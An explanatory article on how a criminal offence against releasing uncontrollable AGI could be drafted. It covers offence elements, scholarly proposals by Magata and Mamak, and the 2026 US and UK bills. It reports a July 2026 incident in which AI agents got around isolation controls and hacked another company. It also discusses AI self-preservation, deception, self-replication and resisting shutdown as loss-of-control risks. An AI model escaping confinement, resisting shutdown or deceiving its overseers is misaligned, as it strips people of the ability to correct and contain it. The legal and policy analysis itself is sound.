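# Making the release of uncontrollable artificial general intelligence a crime: how a statute could be written and what it could not reach

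## What does it mean to make releasing uncontrollable AGI a crime?

A law against releasing uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let prosecutors charge people and companies that release an AI system nobody can reliably stop, correct or confine. Its supporters want the law to apply before any catastrophe happens, because they fear that people could not undo it.

"Release" here covers a company putting a system into service and a researcher publishing a system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can then copy and run. It also covers a system escaping from the computers its developer meant to keep it on. The developer may not have intended the escape, which is one reason such a law is hard to write.

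### The parts of an offence

Lawyers divide a criminal offence into a few components, and two British driving offences illustrate them. Both got their present wording from the *Road Traffic Act 1991*. A person commits dangerous driving by driving a vehicle dangerously on a road or other public place. Causing death by dangerous driving also requires that the driving caused a death.

The driving is the prohibited act, or *actus reus*, and it has to be voluntary. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template the American Law Institute published in 1962 that many US states have drawn on, a convulsion or a movement during sleep does not count. A failure to act counts only where the law imposes a duty to act, and possession counts if the possessor knew about the thing for long enough to get rid of it. The rules on failure to act and possession could matter for AI, since a developer may be accused of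 failing to switch a system off or of keeping one it should have destroyed.

When an offence requires a result, such as a death, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant's conduct caused it. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most serious crime in England and Wales, explains the test for fatal driving in its *Road Traffic* guidance. The prosecutor must show that the victim would have lived but for the driving, that the driving was more than a trivial cause, though it need not be the main one, and that the death was not too remote from the driving for it to make sense to blame the driver.

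A defence can defeat the charge even if the driving was as bad as the prosecution alleges. For instance, a driver fleeing a threat to life may plead duress of circumstances. The law also sets a penalty. Dangerous driving carries at most two years in prison, according to *Dangerous Driving*, by the defence solicitors VHS Fletchers; if somebody dies, the maximum is life. The same swerve can fall under either maximum, depending on whether it happens to kill someone.

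### From intent to strict liability

The remaining component is the mental element, or *mens rea*, what the prosecution must prove about the accused's state of mind. The possible mental states are ranked by culpability, and the *Model Penal Code* defines each one unusually precisely.

At the highest level of fault, a person acts purposely when they consciously aim to cause the result, and knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain. Many legal systems treat both as intent. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A negligent person should be aware of such a risk but is not. Under the Code, both recklessness and negligence require a gross departure from proper standards, so they differ in whether the person was aware of the risk, not in the size of the risk. Strict liability, the lowest level, allows conviction without proof of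 any mental element for at least one part of the offence.

English law on driving has an offence for nearly every level of fault. A driver who kills someone with a car, intending to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, commits murder. Careless and dangerous driving are both forms of negligence. Careless driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Dangerous driving falls *far* below that standard, and the danger must be obvious to a competent driver, but the accused need not have noticed it. One CPS example is a driver who hit the accelerator by mistake for the brake. Driving without insurance is a strict liability offence, so an honest belief that the policy was still running is no excuse. But judges are uneasy about convicting a blameless person of a killing, and when Parliament made it a serious crime to cause death while driving uninsured, the Supreme Court held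 in *Hughes* (2013) that the prosecution must still show some fault in the way the accused controlled the car.

The required mental state can also differ between the parts of a single offence. The *Model Penal Code* attaches a mental element to each material part of a crime, and recklessness is enough where a statute does not specify one. Suppose a company deliberately publishes a model's weights without having considered whether anyone could control the model afterwards. The company intended to publish, but it was at most reckless, and perhaps only negligent, about whether the model was uncontrollable, which is the fact that makes the release criminal. A statute against "intentional release" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which facts the intention must cover.

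Civil-law countries, such as Germany and Greece, recognise conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*), in which a person foresees a result as possible and accepts it. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) describes intent as a combination of knowledge and will, whereas a negligent offender may foresee the result but does not accept it. For example, a driver might race through a crowded street knowing that someone may die. A German court can find intent to kill if the driver accepted that possibility, but will find negligence if the driver trusted that all would go well. An English or American lawyer would normally call the driver reckless in either case. The same AI developer could therefore be an intentional criminal in one country and a reckless one in another, on identical evidence.

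### Harm, danger and preparation

Offences also differ in when they are complete. Causing death by dangerous driving is a result offence, complete only when someone has died. Dangerous driving is an endangerment offence, complete once the danger exists, even if nobody is hurt. A preparatory offence covers steps that come before even an attempt. A law against tuning a car for an illegal street race would create one.

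If conduct is a crime before it causes harm, some things are easier to prove. Sachoulidou points out that with an endangerment offence, the court doesn't have to decide whether the defendant caused harm, which is difficult with AI because many people build each system and its behaviour may surprise all of them. But the state then punishes people whose conduct hurt nobody, and may deter useful work as well as dangerous work.

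Legislators normally reserve their heaviest penalties for harm that has happened. That preference is hard to apply to uncontrollable AGI, because if humans no longer run their own affairs, there may be no court left to try anyone. A result offence, which requires that the harm has occurred, could still deter people but could hardly be enforced afterwards. This argument depends on whether loss of control would be permanent, and so on what "loss of control" means.

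### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

AGI is an AI system that matches human ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans in nearly all domains. Authors draw the line between the two in different places. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposed US law, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, so the term also covers AGI. Whether any such definition is precise enough for a criminal court is a separate question.

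Whether a system is AGI and whether it can be controlled are separate questions. An AGI might do exactly what its operators tell it, and a system well short of AGI might escape their control.

The most widely used definition of loss of control, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets a much lower bar, requiring only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A prosecutor could prove loss of control far more easily under the second definition, but that definition would alarm many developers.

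Researchers also distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system works against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another until nobody can follow or reverse what the systems decide. A crime of release suits the active form better, because gradual dependence involves no single act that prosecutors could charge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes deliberate human decisions to release highly autonomous systems among the possible causes of loss of control. Someone might release such a system out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free of human restrictions.

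The fear that a loss of control would be permanent rests on an argument philosophers call instrumental convergence. A system that pursues almost any objective with enough skill has reasons to gather resources, keep itself running and resist interference, because each of these helps it achieve that objective. Operators can find and switch off a faulty machine that merely behaves unpredictably, but a system that resists correction might conceal what it is doing, copy itself to other computers and attack the networks of those trying to stop it. Any surviving copy could make more, so the operators would have to find them all. With most technologies, engineers use what they learn from mistakes to build the next version, but the first serious mistake with such a system might leave nobody able to do so.

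*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the difference between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible". If recovery is extremely costly, investigations and trials can still follow. If it is impossible, the outcome would last indefinitely, even if it fell short of extinction. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, has the worst case in mind when he argues for prohibition, writing that we will not get a second chance to avoid engineering our own extinction.

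Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They rated the case overall as "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Many of the experiments took place in artificial settings, and none gave strong grounds for conclusions about real-world use. Much of the permanence argument depends on autonomous replication, but the two available studies of it had conflicting results. The review covers only systems available by mid-2025, and models have advanced a great deal since. It also did not test the argument about goals, which concerns systems more capable than any in the sample.

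Others think the fear is ill-founded. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* believe that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity and object to treating it like a separate species. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to their essay, reports that they find the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and expect people and organisations to stay in control, with supervising AI becoming a growing part of ordinary jobs.

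The disagreement is about what future systems will be able to do and how people will deploy them, and no court can settle it. If the sceptics are right, a narrow offence would go unused and a broad one would punish useful research to prevent a danger that does not exist. But if they are wrong, a legislature that waits for proof could act too late. Legislators have to choose without knowing who is right, and their choice affects how early the crime should begin.

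### Punishing AI, paying for damage and licensing

The offence discussed here applies to the people and companies that build or release an AI system, not to the system itself. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has argued that a court could also convict an AI system, by analogy with companies, which courts convict although they have no bodies or minds. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) take this idea seriously for cases in which a machine functionally commits a crime and no identifiable person is to blame. They find that a coherent theory is possible but reject it because it would require radical legal change. They recommend changing the criminal law for people instead, as this offence does, because modest changes, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits.

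Civil liability is meant to compensate people who are harmed. After a car crash, the injured person can sue the driver, whose insurer usually pays, and need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction brings public condemnation and possibly prison. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that English private law already covers much of the harm done with AI. Employers may have to pay for what their staff do with it, professionals may be liable for using it without reasonable skill and care, and product liability may apply regardless of fault. That may be enough for a faulty diagnosis or a lost contract. But compensation is a poor remedy for a permanent loss of control, because no company could pay for the damage and the victims might be unable to claim.

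Under administrative law, a regulator issues driving licences, sets conditions and withdraws permission, often before anyone is harmed. In *Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems*, the Singapore Academy of Law's Law Reform Committee asks whether such regulatory sanctions might be preferable to criminal ones for AI.

A single statute can contain both civil penalties and crimes. Under the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the British campaign group ControlAI, a designated supplier of computing power that fails to keep a register of its customers would face a civil penalty. A person who intentionally develops superintelligence would commit a crime and face up to life in prison. A company convicted of the same crime would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A regulator's fine can also be very large, so the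 crime is distinguished by the trial, the proof of guilt and the criminal record rather than the amount of money. A legislature can also use criminal law to enforce licensing. Driving without a licence is an offence, and a legislature could apply the same rule to AI.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until recently, criminalizing the release of uncontrollable AGI was mostly a topic for law journals. Then, in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot". On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a forthcoming bill with prison terms of up to 20 years. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough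 to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill, which includes criminal penalties, in the British Parliament. Sanders and Casar had not yet introduced theirs by then, and neither bill has good prospects of becoming law.

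## What offences have criminal lawyers proposed?

Legal scholars proposed crimes of this kind before the bills of 2026. In *Arrival of Singularity and Role of Criminal Law* (2021), Osamu Magata, a professor at Chuo University in Japan, suggests punishing researchers who develop AGI without building in a safety system. Magata explains at length why the law needs a new crime but does not draft one. In *AGI crimes?* (2024), Kamil Mamak, a Polish criminal lawyer, suggests punishing anyone who introduces an AGI that nobody controls, and offers a draft of three short paragraphs.

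### Why existing crimes come too late

Magata starts from the "singularity", the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and people lose control of it. Magata dates this to the creation of the first superintelligence and accepts that it may never happen. But the happy future that optimists predict is just as unproven, and Magata thinks it irresponsible to rely on it when being wrong would mean the destruction or enslavement of humanity. Magata also thinks voluntary rules would not be enough. A Japanese conference on AI policy published draft guidelines for AI research in 2017, but Magata expects researchers who are hopeful about AGI to keep competing whatever such guidelines recommend.

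Magata doubts that prosecutors could use existing crimes. Most are result offences, and waiting for a result like this one before punishing anybody would be "completely pointless". A court can convict someone of an attempt without any result, but only if the attempt created a specific danger to whatever the crime protects, which early AGI research might never do. Preparatory offences apply earlier, so a person who buys petrol to burn down a house may already be guilty of one. That person intends the fire, but a researcher who buys chips to train an AGI usually intends to build something useful, and preparatory offences cannot reach researchers who lack even conditional intent.

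A prosecutor might argue that a developer who publicly warns of extinction and keeps building has at least foreseen it. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the developer accepted that outcome, and most developers would say they were trying to prevent it.

Waiting until an AI system causes harm might not make a conviction any easier. *'Hard AI Crime'* uses its title phrase for cases in which an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but no human is criminally responsible under present rules. The people who designed and deployed the agent did not intend the harm. The more autonomous the agent is, the harder it is for them to anticipate what it will do, so a court may find no recklessness or negligence either. Magata's approach avoids this difficulty because it punishes developers for how they build a system, so the prosecutor would not need to show that they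 foresaw what it went on to do.

### The "autonomous existence of humankind"

In Japanese criminal-law theory, as in German, a criminal law has to protect an identifiable interest. The law of murder protects life, for example, and the law of theft protects property. Magata finds no existing interest that corresponds to humanity's control over its own affairs and proposes a new one, the "autonomous existence of humankind". Protecting it would mean preserving the present state of affairs, in which human beings live autonomously. The new interest would cover an outcome that the law of murder could not, in which everyone survives but AI systems run the world. Magata admits that this interest is highly unusual and may need its own theory of criminal law.

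A new crime would also restrict the freedom of research, so Magata requires it to satisfy the principle of proportionality. Lawyers usually divide this principle into three tests: the law must be a suitable means to its purpose, the punishment must be necessary, and the law's benefits must balance its drawbacks.

Magata expects suitability to be the main problem, because legislators would need "considerable certainty" that the conduct they punish is harmful. They would have to explain how a particular kind of AGI research leads to people losing their autonomy. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is well short of that standard. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes one step of the argument more credible, but it did not end in a permanent loss of control.

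Magata asks whether legislators who cannot find enough evidence may make an exception to proportionality because the possible harm is immeasurable, but leaves the question open. Such an exception would be hard to limit, because anyone can describe a catastrophe large enough to outweigh weak evidence, and proportionality is supposed to protect people from laws made on that basis. Magata does urge researchers to assess calmly how realistic the harm is. Magata also notes that environmental criminal law already punishes people before harm occurs.

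### A duty to build in safety

Magata suggests two crimes of omission: developing AGI without an appropriate program to prevent it from becoming hostile to humans, and developing AGI without an appropriate safety system to keep it from becoming uncontrollable. Punishing all AGI research that might threaten human autonomy would, in Magata's view, restrict researchers too much. Lawyers call the suggested crimes "genuine" omissions because the statute makes the failure itself a crime, whether or not it has consequences. A British driver who fails to stop after injuring someone in an accident commits the same type of offence.

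This design avoids much of the problem of proving intention, because the prosecutor would have to prove only that a researcher left out a safeguard the law required, not that the researcher wanted or accepted a catastrophe. Magata does not say what mental element should apply to the omission. Japan's Penal Code requires intent unless a statute provides otherwise, so without such a provision, a company that honestly believed its safety system was good enough might escape conviction.

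Magata concedes that what counts as an "appropriate" program or system is controversial, and that the scope of the crime will stay ambiguous until legislators define the term. Their definition would also determine how much the law restricts. If nobody yet knows how to keep AGI reliably under control, a strict standard would be impossible to meet and the duty would amount to a ban on developing AGI. But if companies' normal safeguards were enough, the law might change very little.

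Magata wants the duty to begin before AI reaches human level, because control becomes difficult after that. But "before" could extend back indefinitely, as Magata notes, and nearly all AI research so far has come before AGI. Legislators would have to decide at what stage the duty begins to restrict researchers' freedom, and Magata does not propose a stage. Leaving that question open was easier in 2021 than after OpenAI released Astra.

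Criminal law might also drive some researchers underground, where their work could be more dangerous. In a footnote, Magata suggests that the state could require reports on AGI research and punish those who fail to make them. Investigators would still have to find the secret laboratory, but this offence might then be the simplest of Magata's suggestions to prove in court, because the only technical question for the judge would be whether the project counted as AGI research.

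Magata describes two conflicting ideas about penalties. The first is that punishment should not exceed the wrong. This suggests a light sentence for a researcher who omits a safeguard, because the omission may have created only an abstract danger with little chance of causing actual harm. The second is that the law would protect the future of all humanity, which perhaps justifies the threat of heavy penalties. Magata asks scholars to work out which idea should prevail.

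### Mamak's AGI crimes

Magata believes that the rules must apply worldwide, since a laboratory outside their reach could still create a superintelligence. Many people who want to regulate AGI conclude from this that states should first reach an international agreement. Mamak argues that national criminal law should also be one of the tools. A parliament can pass a criminal statute without waiting for a treaty, and Mamak hopes that creating such offences would motivate and speed up further regulation.

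According to Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), international lawyers have given most attention to AI that worsens existing threats, as in autonomous weapons and targeting. The existential risk from AGI belongs to a different category and has had less of their attention, which strengthens the case for not waiting. But Mamak presents national crimes only as a complement to other legal responses.

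Królikiewicz (2025), in *Sztuczna inteligencja w ujęciu odpowiedzialności karnej*, quotes Mamak's draft in Polish. In English it reads roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who introduces an uncontrolled artificial general intelligence is liable to punishment.
2. If the person who commits the act in paragraph 1 acts unintentionally, that person is liable to punishment.
3. Anyone who prepares to commit the offence in paragraph 1 is liable to punishment.

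Mamak sets no penalties. As Królikiewicz explains the draft, an AGI is "uncontrolled" if people cannot influence the direction of its actions or cannot switch it off, so one that people could direct but not switch off would count. To "introduce" such an AGI is to do something that leads it to act without control. A programmer might do this by writing code, and a company director by launching the product. Creating AGI is not in itself a crime, but before starting a system, developers must make sure that a human will always be able to control it.

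This explanation does not make fully clear whether the crime is complete at launch, if the AGI is already beyond control, or only once the AGI has acted without control. If prosecutors had to wait for the AGI to act, Mamak's main offence might apply nearly as late as the existing crimes that Magata criticises.

Paragraph 1 covers intentional conduct, which in Polish law includes conditional intent. A director who foresaw that the AGI might be uncontrollable, accepted this and launched it anyway would commit the main offence. Paragraph 2 covers people who commit the offence unintentionally because they fail to take due care, if they foresaw or could have foreseen it. It therefore includes negligence and some conduct that an English lawyer would call reckless. A developer who took all the care that the circumstances required and still lost control would be innocent, because the paragraph does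 not create strict liability.

The Polish Penal Code also limits the punishment for a careless release, because a crime with a minimum sentence of three years or more can only be committed intentionally. Unless parliament made an exception, the unintentional offence could not carry such a minimum, however bad the consequences.

Paragraph 3 of Mamak's draft would allow the police to act before a release. However, preparation in Polish law means taking steps *in order to* commit the offence, such as obtaining the means or drawing up a plan. Someone who wanted to free an AGI from human control could therefore be guilty of preparation, but a company that meant to keep its AGI under control could not, however weak its safeguards were. Magata finds the same weakness in existing preparatory offences.

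### The Polish common-danger offences

Mamak's draft is structured much like the common-danger offences in Articles 163 to 168 of the Polish Penal Code. Article 163 § 1 punishes anyone who causes an event that threatens the life or health of many people, or property on a large scale. The listed events include fires, floods, collapsing buildings, explosions, the spread of poisonous substances and the release of nuclear energy. Paragraph 1 of Mamak's draft replaces the dangerous event with the introduction of an uncontrolled AGI.

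Under Article 163 § 2, a person who causes such an event unintentionally receives a lower penalty. Mamak's paragraph 2 uses almost the same wording but specifies no penalty. Article 168 punishes preparation for the intentional offence in Article 163 § 1 and for some other offences, and Mamak's paragraph 3 does the same for the intentional AGI offence. Neither text punishes preparation for the unintentional offence, which would make little sense because people do not plan to be careless.

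The Code uses the same formula for unintentional conduct in many places, so the wording alone does not prove that Mamak modelled the new crimes on these articles. But the resemblance is close enough that Polish judges could use familiar concepts to interpret them.

Under Article 163, the prosecutor must prove that a fire threatened many people or a great deal of property. Mamak's draft has no such requirement, because it treats an uncontrolled AGI as dangerous in itself. That would make prosecution easier, but a court could convict someone whose AGI had put nobody at risk.

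Mamak's draft also has no equivalent of Article 164, which punishes people who create an immediate danger of a fire, explosion or similar event, even unintentionally. Suppose a developer's carelessness almost lets an AGI escape, but a technician happens to notice in time. The developer has not introduced an uncontrolled AGI, and cannot be guilty of attempting or preparing to do so without intending it. The draft would therefore not punish the developer, although a near miss like this is likely to be the best warning a legislature gets. A clause modelled on Article 164 would cover such cases.

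The Polish offences also suggest that the gap Magata describes is narrower in some countries. Article 165 punishes people who endanger many lives in other ways, including by disrupting the automatic processing of data, even unintentionally. A Polish prosecutor might use it against a developer whose AI escaped and shut down a hospital's computers. But if the AI escaped and quietly copied itself to other machines, the prosecutor might not yet be able to prove that it had endangered anyone. Magata mentions endangerment offences only in footnotes, as a concept for future discussion, and does not ask what the existing ones would cover.

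### Replies and other proposals

Królikiewicz approves of Mamak's three offences and expects them to deter people, including those who might want to work on malicious AGI. But the article is mainly about whether courts could hold AI systems themselves responsible, and Królikiewicz endorses the offences only briefly, without examining the difficulties with their wording.

Królikiewicz is more doubtful about some broader crimes that Abbott and Sarch suggested in 2019. One is developing a system that foreseeably risks serious harm, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular danger. Another is designing or operating a potentially harmful AI system without naming a person responsible for it, which they compare to driving without a licence. Because a register of responsible people would be a burden to administer, they propose that the manufacturer or supplier be responsible by default for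 a commercial product, and the owner, developer or user for any other. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a system was AGI for either crime. But Królikiewicz objects that practically all software involves some risk, so companies might give up useful work. Mamak's draft is less open to that objection because it covers only uncontrolled AGI.

Miskolczi, a prosecutor who was the chief codifier of Hungary's Criminal Code of 2012, is more pessimistic about regulation in general. In *Human futures in the age of Artificial General Intelligence*, Miskolczi writes that many people who recommend controls on AI themselves recognise that these would have a limited effect at best and might be entirely inadequate. Although the criticism is general, it applies to both Magata and Mamak, since neither offers evidence that developers would obey.

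*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) goes further than either of them and sees a case for strict liability when developers create AI agents that cause systemic risks, meaning large-scale and irreversible damage to whole societies, economies or infrastructures. It compares these developers to chemical manufacturers, which can be liable for a substance that gets into a river even if they were not negligent. Developers would likewise be liable for agents that escaped their control. But the paper also says developers could be held responsible for failing to put proper safeguards in place. That is a reason for punishing careless developers, but it does not explain why a developer with excellent safeguards should be a criminal.

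Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, rejects strict liability because a conviction would express less condemnation if a company could be convicted after doing everything right. Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and formerly a lawyer in Australia, wrote in response to the escape of OpenAI's agents. Humans who did what the agents did would have committed a series of crimes, but Slabe finds no existing offence that clearly fits what OpenAI did.

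Slabe's solution adapts a British law of 2023. Under that law, a large organisation commits a crime if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In the AI version, the prosecutor would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system and that the system's conduct had caused harm above a certain threshold. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe calls this in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed, and justifies the reversal by noting that the company holds the evidence.

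Prosecutors could use this offence without defining AGI or loss of control, which makes it easier to apply to incidents like the one in July. Under Mamak's draft, they would first have to prove that OpenAI's agents were an AGI and that nobody could direct them or switch them off. Magata's offences might fit better, because OpenAI was testing the agents with reduced safeguards, but only if the law treated the test as AGI research.

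Slabe's offence has the limitation that Magata set out to overcome. It would apply only after an AI system had caused serious harm, so it would not cover an AGI that was merely dangerous. It could still help indirectly, because the threat of prosecution for smaller accidents would give companies a reason to improve their safeguards before they built anything as powerful as AGI.

Magata and Mamak both want a law that targets AGI and applies before a catastrophe, which makes them closer to each other than to Slabe. They differ mainly on whether a developer who has not released anything and does not intend to lose control can already be guilty of a crime.

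| | Magata | Mamak |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Developing AGI without an appropriate safety system or a program to prevent hostility | Introducing an uncontrolled AGI |
| Earliest intervention | During research, at a stage still to be fixed | When someone prepares an intentional release |
| Mental element | Not specified | Intent for the main offence and for preparation; lack of due care for the unintentional offence |
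| Secret research | Possible duty to report, with punishment for failing to do so | No separate offence |
| Penalties | Undecided between light and heavy | Not set |
| International rules | Necessary for the law to work | Desirable, but national law need not wait for them |

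## What would the bills in Congress and Parliament punish?

Magata and Mamak outlined possible crimes but set no penalties. The two bills of September 2026 would set maximum sentences of 20 years in prison in the United States and life in the United Kingdom. Both would punish people for developing a dangerous AI system as well as for releasing it. Although their sponsors talk mainly about losing control, neither bill would require prosecutors to prove that a system was uncontrollable. Both would prohibit systems with certain abilities, because the sponsors believe nobody could control such systems.

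### The American definition of superintelligence

Sanders and Casar published a summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September. Some of the changes they made between those dates affect who could go to prison.

The "match or exceed" test in Sanders and Casar's summary would have covered AGI, but the introduced text is narrower. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so an AGI that only equalled people would fall outside the definition. The summary also counted any system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the required level. This matters most for published weights, because anyone who has them can train the model further.

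*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that a system also counts as a superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary mentioned only disempowerment, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Under either version, the prosecutor would have to prove what the system could do, whether or not it had ever disobeyed anyone.

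### Six precursor traits

The definition of superintelligence may matter less in practice than the bill's list of precursor traits. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the bill defines a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. A system with even one of them would be illegal. Schlangen identifies two of the six, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more. Together they are the capacity to:

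- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it;
- get around restrictions and hack into computers;
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning help people to design them;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

The sixth may be the ability to resist being switched off. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors' 3 September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of the dangerous abilities the ban would cover. Of the abilities the sponsors have mentioned, this one is closest to what most people mean by an uncontrollable system.

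The list probably brings AGI back within the ban, because a system that matched human ability across most kinds of intellectual work could automate AI research. Schlangen's main objection is that the list also describes models already in use.

The summary of 3 September contained no such list. Under it, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a system while fixing the problem. Under the introduced text, a company that found one of the traits in its own model might already possess an illegal system.

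### Developing, possessing, funding and deploying

The summary described a ban on developing or deploying a superintelligence. For systems with a precursor trait, the introduced bill would also ban possession and funding, according to Reason, and it covers both internal and external deployment. A researcher who downloaded the weights of a prohibited model would possess it, and an investor could commit a crime just by funding one. The rule on internal deployment would apply to a company that let only its own staff use a model. This matters because a system can escape before the company offers it to customers, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

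None of these acts is "release" in the sense of letting a system out of confinement, though external deployment comes close. If a system escaped, the prosecutor could charge the developer with developing or possessing it, without having to prove that the developer had released it.

The bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If the courts gave recklessness its usual American meaning, an investor who paid to train a laboratory's next model, knowing that it was quite likely to be able to automate AI research, could be guilty even without wanting it to have that ability.

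### The pause on advanced AI

The bill would also stop work on "advanced" AI systems, defined in its section-by-section summary as those trained with 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) or more operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above the same threshold pose a systemic risk. Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

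After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs".

### Attempts and penalties

According to the summary, the penalties apply to any person or entity that "attempts to violate or circumvent the pauses and prohibitions". Because this covers the pauses, a person could face prison over an ordinary large model that came nowhere near superintelligence. Circumvention might include splitting one training run into several smaller ones to keep each below the threshold. In American law, an attempt normally requires a purpose to commit the crime, so a reckless developer whose system turned out to be harmless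 would probably not be guilty of attempt.

The summary compares its 20-year maximum for individuals with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti writes that the introduced bill allows up to 20 years "in some cases", which implies that some violations carry less.

According to the summary, companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that a government permanently dissolves a company or cancels its charter. American companies normally get their charters from a state. The bill's new federal charters might provide a simpler method, because the department could presumably revoke a charter to bar a company from advanced AI without dissolving it.

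### The British definition

Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill of their own. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that ControlAI had published the draft by the day before. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The definition that Pinsent Masons quote from the introduced bill matches the one in ControlAI's draft almost word for word, so the draft is a good guide to the other provisions, though some details may have changed.

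The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It is unclear whether a system must be able to do this to all of them or only one.

This definition does not compare the system with human intelligence, so a specialised hacking system might qualify even if it could do nothing else, and an AGI that posed no threat to the state would not. The system also does not have to be out of control. An AI able to overpower the police would be a superintelligence even if a general could reliably command it. The prohibition binds the Crown, so the government could not lawfully build one for itself. Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment with a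 definition closer to loss of control, covering systems that can "escape human oversight" as well as autonomously compromise national security and upend international stability, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

### The British offences

The main offence is developing a superintelligence, or facilitating its development, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. "Facilitating" has a very wide meaning. It includes activities designed to produce a material improvement in a "precursor skill", the draft's term for a precursor trait. The Home Secretary would have to specify at least four such skills in regulations:

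- carrying out cyberattacks;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
- acquiring financial resources;
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons.

The system must be able to do these things independently, without meaningful human direction.

Suppose a British security firm deliberately trains an AI to break into computer networks on its own, so that its clients can find their weaknesses before criminals do. Under the draft, the firm seems to be intentionally facilitating the development of superintelligence, even if nobody there is interested in superintelligence. The employees responsible could face life in prison, and the draft rules out the defence that the firm intended to produce benefits or was following a voluntary code of practice.

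The draft makes it a separate crime, with the same penalties, to intentionally pursue automated AI research. The crime applies only if the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research without a person approving them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore let AI agents run thousands of experiments as long as its researchers approved the plan before each stage. The corresponding American trait, as Reason quotes it, has no such condition and covers a system that greatly accelerates research as well as one that automates it.

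Under the draft, deploying or operating a superintelligence is a crime only if the person does it intentionally. The draft does not specify whether the person must know that the system is a superintelligence or need only intend to switch it on. It also contains no offence of letting a system escape. If one escaped by accident, prosecutors would have to show that its developers had been reckless in creating it.

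The Home Secretary would also have to prescribe precautions for AI developers, such as filtering training data and making sure that training does not reward a model for behaviour that builds a precursor skill. A developer who failed to take these precautions without a reasonable excuse would commit an offence punishable only by a fine. The clause that sets the fine refers to the wrong subsection, and Parliament would need to correct this before anyone could safely rely on the clause.

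### Recklessness in the British bill

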